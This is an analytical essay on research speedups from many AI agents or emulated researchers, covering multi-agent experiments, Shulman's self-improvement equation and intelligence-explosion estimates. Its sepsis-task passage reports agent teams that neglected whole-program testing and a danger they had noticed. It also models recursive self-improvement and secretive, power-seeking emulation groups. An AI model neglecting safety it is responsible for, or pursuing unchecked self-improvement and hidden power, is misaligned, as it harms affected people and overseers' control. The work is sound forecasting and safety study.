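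AI agents resemble emulated researchers only in part. An agent's network normally stays fixed while it works, so it can draw only on its current session and on what it and its teammates have written down. By contrast, an emulated physicist would learn from every week of work. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and agents have no career or family to think about. Most finish their work within hours or days. They are also far cheaper than emulations would be. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, the word fragments a model writes. At that price, the agents' output in one 1,000-agent project comes to about $3 per agent per hour, not counting the text they read. An emulation would cost about $40,000 per hour on the central estimate for 2026.

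### Thousands of separate problems

Extra workers are most useful when they don't need to talk to each other. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which one unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them.

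An instance working on number theory doesn't depend on one working on graph theory, so twice as many instances can work through twice as many problems in the same time. For work like this, λ is close to 1 until no problems the model can solve are left on the list. A thousand copies of a mathematician could divide a list in the same way. Giving each of the roughly 3,600 remaining problems to a second copy would probably achieve much less, because copies tend to get stuck in the same places.

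### Projects that people had already divided up

A single large proof is harder to divide among agents. In September 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days and proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements it depends on, so any agent could look up which statements were ready to prove. A researcher occasionally set priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon.

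The agents also had a proof to follow, a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's from 1995. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, says in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, only what formalisation can now do. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a similar project on the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, formalised it in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

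*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a sequel to the Fermat project in which a much larger team, with one lead agent and 999 helpers, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team. But the agents ran on a newer model, and they started with 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. They also needed only a third as many output tokens.

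The extra agents probably account for only part of the ninefold speedup. The first team wrote about 23 million tokens per hour and the second about 70 million, so a team at least ten times as large wrote only about three times as fast. Many of the 1,000 agents presumably spent much of the run waiting for Lean to check a proof or for another agent's result.

In September 2026, the largest team, made up of OpenAI's agents, resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that the work took 88 hours. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the run would have cost a customer several million dollars. For 10,000 emulations working 88 hours at $40,000 an hour each, the cost would be about $35 billion.

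Human researchers did much of the coordinating. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that they chose which version of the problem each group of agents worked on, moved agents between problems, and passed insights from one group to another. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell from the run how much the other 9,999 contributed. Researchers at New York University and Anthropic also allege, according to Tech Times UK, that OpenAI took advantage of leaked details of their research. If the allegation is true, people had already worked out part of this route too.

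### Teams that build one program

Software projects come closer to a controlled experiment, because engineers can give teams of different sizes the same job and count how many tests the finished program passes. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave teams six hours to recreate large existing programs from scratch without internet access. All the teams used the same model, and no agent was in charge. Each agent chose a piece of work, announced it to the others, and merged the result into the shared program.

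| Agents | Tests passed after six hours (mean of five programs) | First half-hourly check above 30% on one program, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | After more than 2 hours |
| 8 | 20.7% | 90 minutes |
| 32 | 26.5% | 60 minutes |
| 128 | 28.8% | 30 minutes |

On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent passed 33.9 percent of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9 percent, and 1,024 agents passed 55.1 percent.

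The times are more useful than the final scores for estimating λ because they measure how long each team took to reach the same point, whereas higher scores may require passing harder tests. Going from 8 agents to 128 made the work about three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4. That is close to the working value of 0.5 for copies, but it comes from one program and half-hourly measurements. The agents were also reproducing known behaviour, not discovering anything new. *Avalon-M1* mentions another test, in which Anthropic gave teams of one to 100 agents tasks lasting 24 hours and also found diminishing returns.

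How a team organises itself can matter as much as its size. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares two coordination systems at the software company Cursor. Teams of agents used each system to rebuild the SQLite database from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. Merge conflicts occurred when agents made incompatible changes to the same file. With one of the models, the old system produced more than 70,000 of these conflicts before staff paused it in its second hour, while the new system produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours.

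Under Cursor's old system, planning agents unaware of each other built three separate packages for the same part of the database. Cursor reduced the duplication by having planners make sure that no two branches of the project decided the same question, and it added a neutral agent to settle conflicts. After four hours, teams using the new system passed 73 to 85 percent of the tests, compared with 11 to 77 percent for teams using the old one.

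Splitting the work into smaller parts does not avoid these conflicts. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) points out that when more agents share a job of fixed size, each agent's part gets smaller but depends more on the others' parts.

### Teams that work on one research problem

Small teams of identical agents can do much better than the same number working alone. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested this on 25 unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the agents had to work out by playing. Teams of three agents that shared their findings completed 4.6 percent of games. Three independent agents completed 1.4 percent, counting a game as completed if any of the three finished it, and matching the team would have taken 13 of them. Teams of five completed 8.0 percent, compared with 2.2 percent for five independent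 agents, and matching the team would have taken 33. All of the five-agent teams' successes came from four games.

The teams also improved on earlier results in two research tasks. In one, agents had to pack irregular tiles into the smallest possible rectangle. In the best run, the first agent suggested placing each tile where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was slow and barely raised the score. A second agent read the suggestion, wrote a faster version and searched more positions. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 agents working alone for the same three hours. In the other task, four agents compressed a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes. The best human version was 2,461 bytes, and the best from four agents working separately was 3,160.

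These agents started out identical, but each was instructed to declare a different approach and to keep some variation even after adopting a colleague's idea. They could also check every change against a score. Where progress was hard to measure, Park and colleagues found that teams did no better than independent attempts. Communication also took time at first, and teams did worse than independent agents when each agent had only a small budget.

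Other studies found smaller gains or none. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents beat one on three of four tasks, by 21 percent on one of them. They brought no gain on the fourth, which was to improve the training of a small language model. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) reports that when agents shared findings and had specialised roles, their graphics-chip code ran with 1.9 to 27.5 percent less delay than code from independent agents. *AIRA_2* (2026) offers a formula for how performance depends on the number of agents and the time they have, but the formula assumes diminishing returns, so it isn't independent evidence for them.

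None of these experiments measures how the pace of discovery on one open research problem changes as a team grows from one agent to thousands. Trammell proposes a test that would measure this, in which larger and larger groups of agents spend a fixed period training a small language model. He also suggests checking whether better coordination tools allow more agents to be useful.

A laboratory might run teams of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents several times each and plot progress against team size, both on logarithmic scales. The slope would be an estimate of λ, and if the line went flat, that would mark the parallel ceiling. A large team could use up the easy improvements even in a short period, so it would help to measure how long each team takes to reach the same modest improvement. The laboratory would also have to decide whether every agent gets its own chips for test runs. If the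 number of chips stayed fixed as teams grew, the results would partly reflect a shortage of chips.

### Work that falls between agents

A team can also overlook something that each of its members would have noticed alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both requirements was impossible on the test data, so the agents had to choose between caution and cost.

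With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the two weakest. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams also did worse than single agents, but the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points with the other four models.

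Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer handled one part, and often nobody tested the complete program on real data. Agents in teams were also less likely to fix a danger they noticed. Across the five models, single agents led by an average of 24 points on the sepsis task. Controlling for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm or tried to fix it reduced the lead to 4 points, so those three behaviours account for 84 percent of the gap.

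This evidence is good but imperfect. Another AI model judged the behaviours from transcripts with access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its judgements with quotations. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file. This brought most teams back to about the level of a single agent. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility still left teams below that level.

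Single agents also have a weakness that adding more would not remove. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. The same model, used as a reviewer, would probably approve many attempts that a good researcher would reject. Lin reports that reviewers using different models or different information caught different mistakes.

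A company with many agents may therefore speed up less than their number suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development. But Anthropic also considers the model far from able to replace its research scientists, so the result may reflect the ability of each agent more than the limits of copying.

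### From agents to emulated people

The results about dividing work probably carry over best to copied researchers, because they depend more on the job than on who does it. Copies of a mathematician could divide 4,000 separate problems among themselves as easily as agents do, but they would need something like Prove2Me to cooperate on one long proof.

Emulated people would communicate much more slowly than AI agents. In Zhan and colleagues' system, each agent's new findings go to every other agent. If 1,000 emulations each posted a 50-word note every hour, each would need more than three hours to read one hour's notes at 250 words per minute. But people have more practice at working with colleagues. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with a clear request and result, but have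 more trouble dealing with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

Emulations should also gain more than AI agents from staying on a project. In one of the *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* tasks, a team that periodically cleared its session histories ended 15 percent ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. Clearing the histories resembles restarting spurs from a fresh state, but an emulated physicist restarted this way would lose the expertise she was building up.

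Diffusion of responsibility would probably affect emulated researchers too, since psychologists first studied it in people. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that agents stay within their assigned tasks partly because developers train them to follow instructions closely. An emulated physicist might check a colleague's work out of curiosity or pride, or might neglect a dull check that an agent would carry out. Either way, a laboratory could use the remedy that worked for agents and make one copy responsible for the whole experiment.

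A project that could afford only 20 emulations would be closest in size to the small teams of AI agents. Eight agents were barely better than one at recreating programs, but teams of three to five did far better than independent agents on some puzzles and research tasks. The first emulations might therefore gain most from working together on problems where they can test each idea quickly.

Cursor got results of similar quality when an expensive model did the planning and a cheap one wrote the code, which cut the cost of the coding agents from $9,373 to $411. The project could not save money this way, because an average programmer's emulation would be no cheaper to run than a top programmer's. It would do better to give routine work to AI agents or human staff.

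## Copies that improve emulation itself

A project could also have its emulations improve the software that runs them. If copies of its best engineer found a way to run a brain on half as many chips, the same machines could run twice as many copies of her, and all of them could look for the next improvement. Carl Shulman argued in 2008 that this loop could make progress explode. Whether that happens depends mostly on how quickly improvements get harder to find and on the minimum hardware an emulated brain needs.

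### Shulman's equation

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman starts the loop at wage parity, when the project can copy its own engineers for less than it costs to hire new ones. From then on, it has enough skilled people and is limited only by hardware. Shulman adds that a few thousand people of very uneven ability must still have been making good progress then, since their work brought the cost down. A much larger workforce made up only of the best of them should do far better.

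He describes the loop with three quantities:

- **s** is the stock of research, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulation design.
- **h** is the amount of hardware the project has.
- **e** is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The project then has h · e copies at work, and each adds one researcher-year to the stock every year:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

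Shulman holds h fixed in the short run and lets e rise with s. He concludes that steady doubling requires a very specific function e(s), and a different one for each amount of hardware. With much less hardware, improvement would become very slow. With ten times as much, the result would be "an immediate explosion of improvement in software". He does not solve the equation.

### Slowing, steady and runaway growth

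The simplest choice is to make e a power of s, so that e = c · s^a. Doubling the stock of research then multiplies the number of copies per machine by 2^a. The stock's percentage growth rate is h · c · s^(a−1), which falls, stays constant or rises as s grows, depending on whether a is below, equal to or above 1. If s₀ is the stock at the start and g₀ its growth rate at the start, the solutions are:

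- **a below 1:** s = s₀ · (1 + (1 − a)g₀t)^(1/(1−a)). Growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling.
- **a equal to 1:** s = s₀ · exp(g₀t), which is ordinary exponential growth.
- **a above 1:** s = s₀ · (1 − (a − 1)g₀t)^(−1/(a−1)). The stock reaches infinity at time 1/((a − 1)g₀), so a real project would have to run into some limit before then.

Suppose 1,000 people spent ten years developing emulation, so s₀ is 10,000 researcher-years, and the project starts with hardware for 1,000 copies. The stock initially grows by 10 percent a year. The table shows how many copies the same hardware can run later, as a multiple of the starting number.

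| Years on the original hardware | Years with ten times the hardware | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 8 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 4.5 | 64 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 7.4 | Infinite |

### What ten times the hardware does

The first two columns show the trouble with Shulman's third conclusion. A project with ten times the hardware goes through the same stages ten times as fast. This holds for any function e(s), because if we measure time in units of h · t, the equation becomes ds/d(ht) = e(s) and hardware drops out. So if a is 0.5, the percentage growth rate falls over time however many machines the project has.

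Shulman is right that doubling at one particular rate, such as once a year, requires a different e(s) for each h. But if a is 1, any amount of hardware gives steady doubling at some rate. In the example, growth is still exponential with ten times the hardware, but the first doubling time falls from about seven years to eight months, which people might well call an explosion.

He reasoned that when a project has little hardware, each software improvement adds little research power, and diminishing returns may offset that gain. A 10 percent improvement adds 10 copies to a staff of 100 and a million to a staff of ten million, but both staffs grow by 10 percent, and the larger one was already finding improvements faster in proportion to its size.

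The first nuclear reactor shows that what sustains a chain reaction can differ from what sets its speed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013), describes the reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 from bricks of uranium and graphite. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Adding bricks raised k, because a neutron was then more likely to hit a uranium atom before escaping. At a k of 1.0006 the reaction sustained itself, but it doubled only every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if all the neutrons had come out immediately and k had been the same. Hardware in Shulman's equation is like the delay, which affects only how fast the reaction grows, although he writes as if it were like the bricks, which determine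 whether the reaction happens at all.

Part of the claim holds if we also assume that people keep doing some of the research. With H human researchers, the equation becomes ds/dt = H + h · e(s). Percentage growth then speeds up only if a, multiplied by the copies' share of all the research, is above 1. Suppose a is 1.5 and the project has 1,000 people and 500 copies. The copies do a third of the work, so the product is 0.5 and percentage growth is slowing. With ten times the hardware, there are 5,000 copies, which do five-sixths of the work. The product is then 1.25, so percentage growth starts to accelerate at once, much as Shulman said.

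The smaller project would also reach an explosion once its copies outnumbered its people by two to one. But if a is 1 or less, no amount of hardware will produce an explosion, so adding hardware works only if returns to emulation research are already high enough.

### Duplication, the parallel ceiling and testing time

Shulman's equation assumes that a million copies do a million times as much research as one. With a parallel exponent λ below 1, it becomes

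ds/dt = (h · e(s))^λ

where s now counts only research that nobody has duplicated. The exponent on s changes from a to λa, so runaway growth requires a to be above 1/λ. With the working value of 0.5 for λ, a would have to be above 2. Ten times the hardware would also speed things up only 3.2 times.

The parallel ceiling has a larger effect. Once the number of copies passes the ceiling, the stock of research grows by the same amount every year, so growth cannot run away for any value of a. In the example with a at 1.5, suppose the ceiling is 8,000 copies and λ is 1. The project with ten times the hardware starts with 10,000 copies, 2,000 of whom contribute nothing. It needs 3.75 years instead of one to make its software eight times as efficient. The copies could also work on tools that raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as s^p, growth keeps accelerating only if λa and λp are both above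 1, so the slower of the two kinds of progress limits growth.

A third limit is the time each round of the improvement loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that improvement in separate rounds can reach infinity in finite time only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the rounds have a minimum length, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

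Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Artificial researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computer speed reaches infinity after four years. Copies running at human speed could not keep shortening their rounds this way. Before moving every copy to a new version of the software, a careful project would have to check that a person running on it stays sane and can still learn, and some faults might take months to show. If each check took three months, there could be only four rounds a year, even with a million copies. Software that became twice as efficient in each round would still improve 16-fold in a year, which is very fast but would not reach infinity in a finite time.

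### Easy gains, sales and leaks

Shulman was answering Robin Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom", published the same day. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes both posts, with the authors' comments.

Hanson agreed that the first successful project would immediately try to make its emulation cheaper, taking every shortcut it could while checking that the emulation stayed sane. He expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come early, so *a* in Shulman's equation would start high and fall. He also thought that most of the savings would come from many small improvements, which one team is unlikely to find alone.

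His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help them build better tools. Engelbart showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and never gained a large lead over others. The comparison is useful for small improvements, but it is weak because Engelbart's tools helped the engineers he already had, whereas each efficiency gain in emulation would make it possible to run more engineers.

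Hanson gave several reasons to doubt that one project could be the only one to benefit from the loop. Dozens of groups would try once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals would follow similar approaches and the leader would be little more than a year ahead. Owners would also find it hard to resist selling emulations, even if sales helped competitors learn how the emulations worked. Revenue would come in slowly, because regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product.

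When a project has a one-year lead, the amount of hardware matters after all, because the project's extra machines don't speed up its rivals. On the original hardware in the example, a year brings gains of only 5 to 17 percent, depending on a. With ten times the hardware, it brings gains of 1.5-fold to 8-fold.

Leaks would shrink the leader's advantage but speed up everyone else. In Shulman's equation, ten equal projects that share all their findings advance as fast as one project with ten times the hardware. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a stronger effect in a model of AI research, where sharing improvements can make a whole field's progress self-amplifying even when no single organisation's progress is.

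In the comments, Hanson accused Shulman of a basic economic confusion. He wrote that making emulations profitably gives a project wealth, but anyone with wealth can invest in research. Yudkowsky answered that the leading project gets its researchers at wholesale prices while everyone else pays retail. Hanson replied that this ignores opportunity cost. If a copy costs $50 an hour to run and customers would pay $200 an hour for it, using it in-house means giving up $200 an hour in revenue.

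Hanson's accounting is correct if the project can sell copies without losing anything else. Shulman argued that it can't, because patents and secrets are hard to protect, so a sale would give away the design and end the project's monopoly. While the project keeps the secret, it can hire four times as many researchers at $50 an hour as a rival with the same budget can at $200. The economist James Miller objected that a promising rival could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman replied that this works only if lenders trust courts to enforce their loans and governments not to seize the company. The dispute therefore depends largely on how long the design would stay secret, which neither of them could know.

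Shulman thought that if a government found out that a private firm had emulation technology, it would use national security law to seize the technology and then run the copies on the country's server farms. He called it absurd to suppose that the government would leave the firm alone, given how much emulations would change.

If a firm did stay private, he thought it could raise money without revealing what it had. Emulations could write books, music and computer games, and an existing company could sell them online without saying who made them. The firm could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms. To prove its success anonymously, it could let someone request a complex original text, which an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would write immediately.

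That proof would not work with copies at human speed, and the other plans depend on very cheap emulations. At the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour, a novel that takes 1,000 hours to write would cost $40 million in computing. At $40 an hour, the figure for 2048 if memory prices keep falling, the same novel would cost $40,000. Secret funding is plausible only once emulations cost well below human wages. A government could start the loop much earlier, because it could pay for emulations that cost more than they earn.

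### Estimates from AI research

Emulation software doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure *a* for it. The nearest evidence is about a similar loop, in which AI systems make AI software more efficient and so run more copies of themselves.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, assumes AI that can do every task in AI research, running on a fixed amount of hardware. It illustrates the feedback loop with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so two AIs can run on the same machine. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the first three take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and any number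 of doublings takes less than eight months in total.

Forethought defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research behind it doubles, which is a in Shulman's equation. But estimates of r from past growth already account for duplication, so they correspond to λa. Either way, growth keeps accelerating if the number is above 1.

For image recognition, the research institute Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised its best guess to between 1 and 4, partly because AI systems also gain new abilities. It then cut that to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers with a fixed amount of hardware could run fewer experiments than past researchers did. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*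 puts the chance that the software loop alone keeps progress accelerating at about 50 percent.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that other estimates combine. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. Efficiency has recently grown by about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research staff by about 0.86, which gives a return of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both capability and efficiency improved fast enough in 49 percent of simulations, and efficiency did in 56 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading such shares as probabilities.

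The efficiency figure is the better guide to emulation. From the first day, an emulated engineer could do every task that needs only a mind and a computer, so a lack of capability would not slow the loop. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among automated researchers, which is a fair comparison for emulation because more copies could run if each needed less computing. But the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it may be too optimistic.

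In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in other sectors as well as software. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedbacks together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5 percent of work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Roughly the same thing happens in Shulman's equation if hardware also grows with research, with h rising as s^b. The exponent becomes a + b, so growth can run away even with a below 1. But building the new hardware would take time, so this would not be the immediate explosion he described.

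The next table shows what different exponents would mean if the first doubling of efficiency took a year.

| Exponent | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for six doublings (64-fold) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 63 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 9.7 years | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 years | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 5.4 years | 8.2 years |
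| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 years | 3.3 years |

Progress eventually fizzles out with an exponent of 0.8 and runs away with 1.07, but over the first six doublings the two differ by less than a factor of two. If software can improve only by a limited amount, whether the exponent is just above or just below 1 matters much less than the equations imply.

### How little hardware a brain could need

Emulation software probably has limited room to improve, because any program has to store the person's brain. Even at one bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses, the record would take up about 21 terabytes, or the memory of about 270 H100 chips. Starting from the central estimate of 20,000 chips per emulation, software could improve about 75-fold at most, or a little over six doublings. But one bit can't record which neurons a synapse connects, let alone how strong it is. At a more realistic ten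 bits per synapse, software could improve at most 7.5-fold, or about three doublings.

At one bit per synapse, 1 percent of the world's AI chips in 2026 could run about 1,500 copies instead of 20, and all of the chips could run about 150,000. That is still far short of the many millions in Shulman's scenario. Reaching those numbers would take much more memory, or a way to describe a brain without listing every synapse.

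If the first working emulation included far more detail than the 2026 estimate assumes, engineers would have more to cut before reaching the same floor. Hanson defended his several orders of magnitude this way, saying they were relative to a first emulation that would probably include much unnecessary detail. The number of copies would then grow faster, but only because the project started with fewer.

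Returns could differ from those in AI research for other reasons too:

- **Retraining.** AI developers may need months to train each new model. Engineers could load a saved brain state into new emulation software straight away, as long as the format had not changed too much.
- **Measuring success.** An AI developer can check a change against a benchmark. Nobody has a benchmark for whether someone is still the same person.
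- **Experiments.** Each test run would occupy as many chips as a working researcher. Test runs would at least get cheaper as the software improved.
- **New abilities.** Part of Forethought's estimate comes from AI systems learning to do new things. A loop that only makes room for more copies of the same person has no such gains.

The last two points in this list and the difficulty of measuring success suggest a lower exponent than in AI research. The lack of retraining is more a reason to expect shorter rounds than a higher exponent. An exponent somewhat below 1 seems more likely than one well above it, except perhaps during the early savings that Hanson expected. This is a guess based on another kind of software, and it could easily be wrong for the first few years of a project that began with a very wasteful emulation.

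### More copies or different minds

The loop relies on copying alone only if each new version runs the same person on less hardware. Ord makes a similar distinction for AI, saying that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. If engineers gave the emulated physicist a larger working memory or made her learn faster, any further speedup would come partly from the changes to her mind and not just from the number of copies.

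In a comment on Hanson's post, Yudkowsky argued that anyone able to make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would also be able to upgrade them. Hanson's reply about unnecessary detail answers this for early efficiency gains, because engineers can find out by trial and error that a model works without tracking certain chemicals, even if they don't know how the brain thinks. It is a weaker answer for later gains. To get below one bit per synapse, engineers would need to know which features of the wiring hold a person's memories and skills, and with that knowledge they could probably change them.

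Shulman did not make this distinction. His e is an "effective" number of researchers, so a mind twice as productive counts as two copies, and he expected the copies to improve their own capabilities as well as their efficiency. Counting quality as quantity is convenient in an equation but misleading for large improvements. Tadepalli points out that if quantity can always replace quality, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Counting a greatly improved physicist as 1,000 ordinary ones has the same problem, because perhaps no number of ordinary copies could do what she does.

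A project could test for the change by giving the old and new versions of an emulation the same problems. If the only difference is that the new version needs fewer chips, the growth still comes from copying. If the new version solves problems that the old one could not solve with any amount of time or help from its own copies, the project has started to build what Bostrom calls a quality superintelligence. On the 2026 figures, savings that leave the mind unchanged would run out after about six doublings at most, so a much larger explosion would have to come from more hardware or changed minds.

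## Strategic power of a group of copies

A government that could run 1,000 copies of a brilliant physicist might ask some to plan a war, run a ministry, win over foreign voters or break into a rival's computers instead of doing physics. A collective superintelligence would have to excel at this kind of work too.

### Which tasks gain from numbers

Administration probably gains most from copying. If one copy can decide 20 planning applications a day, 1,000 can decide 20,000. Fresh copies of one official would also decide identical cases the same way, but an applicant who appealed to a second copy would face the same prejudices.

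Having more copies helps with persuasion when there are many people to persuade. A thousand copies who each held ten conversations a day could hold 3.65 million in a year. But if the goal is to get one president to sign a treaty, only a few copies can usefully talk to her. At the central 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour, a half-hour conversation would cost $20,000, so early emulations would be a very expensive way to reach voters.

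Copying helps with some parts of planning but not others. Jeff Kaufman's *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) suggests restarting an emulation several times from one saved state, assuring some copies that an uncertain claim is true and others that it is false. Each copy can then think through its case without keeping both possibilities in mind. A government could have half its copies plan for a war in which an ally joins and half for one in which it stays out. But somebody still has to judge whether the ally will join, and because copies share errors, 1,000 of them may judge this only about as well as two independent advisers.

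Secrets are harder to keep in a larger group. If each member independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a plan in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is 2 percent for a group of 20 and 63 percent for a group of 1,000. Copies of one discreet person might do better. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* imagines clans of clones jealously guarding their trade secrets. But the technicians and officials around the copies could still leak the plan.

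In a conflict, copies could search a rival's software for flaws in parallel. But copying a general does not provide the soldiers or robots needed to occupy a port.

### Kasparov against the World

A 1999 chess game was a rare test of many coordinated people against one stronger player. In June of that year, Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, began a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each pair of moves took two days. Kasparov had 12 hours to move, four teenage experts had 12 hours to write recommendations, and the players had 18 hours to discuss and vote before the organisers checked the count. The team, called the World, played the move with the most votes, even if it got only 35 percent.

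Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

The World played much better once Irina Krush, one of the four experts and the US women's champion at 15, organised it. She kept a branching record of the moves people had suggested and the replies that refuted them. This reduced duplicated work, and stronger players began sending her their ideas. From move 10 to move 50, the voters followed her recommendation every time.

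Computer analysis later showed that the position was still a draw after move 50. The World lost the game on move 54, when the voters followed Krush in giving up a pawn. Another of the experts, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that would have held the draw, so the team lost because of how it chose among its experts' recommendations.

Later champions have had mixed results against online crowds. Newser's *A Stunning Result in 'Magnus Carlsen vs. the World'* notes that Viswanathan Anand beat one in 2024. In 2025, more than 143,000 players with five coaches drew with Magnus Carlsen in 32 moves, in a variant that shuffles the starting position. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that on move five, 35 percent voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it failed by only 700 votes.

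These games show that many weaker players can come close to a champion and occasionally match one. The World included grandmasters and used chess programs, so the games don't show how many ordinary players equal one Kasparov. Kasparov also read the World's public discussion board during the game, an advantage that an opponent in a real conflict might not have.

A thousand copies of one grandmaster could divide up the lines of play, and they would have no beginners to outvote them, unlike the World Team that played Kasparov in 1999. But they would all overlook the same kinds of move. Kasparov's 35th move in that game, putting his king in the corner, surprised everyone on the other side, including a group of Russian grandmasters who were analysing it. If a grandmaster would never consider such a move, the copies wouldn't either. Numbers can make up for quality when a large search can find the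 answer, but they help much less if nobody in the group would recognise it.

### Shulman's superorganisms

In his 2010 paper, Shulman argues that superorganisms, groups of emulations whose members accept deletion for shared aims, would outcompete emulations who want to go on living, an advantage that does not depend on ability.

A group whose members accept deletion can be more productive because it can keep restarting rested copies and discard failed training experiments. When competition has pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage lets the group outbid other emulations for machines. Members with the same aims could also limit their own copying, which would keep the price of their work up without patents or courts.

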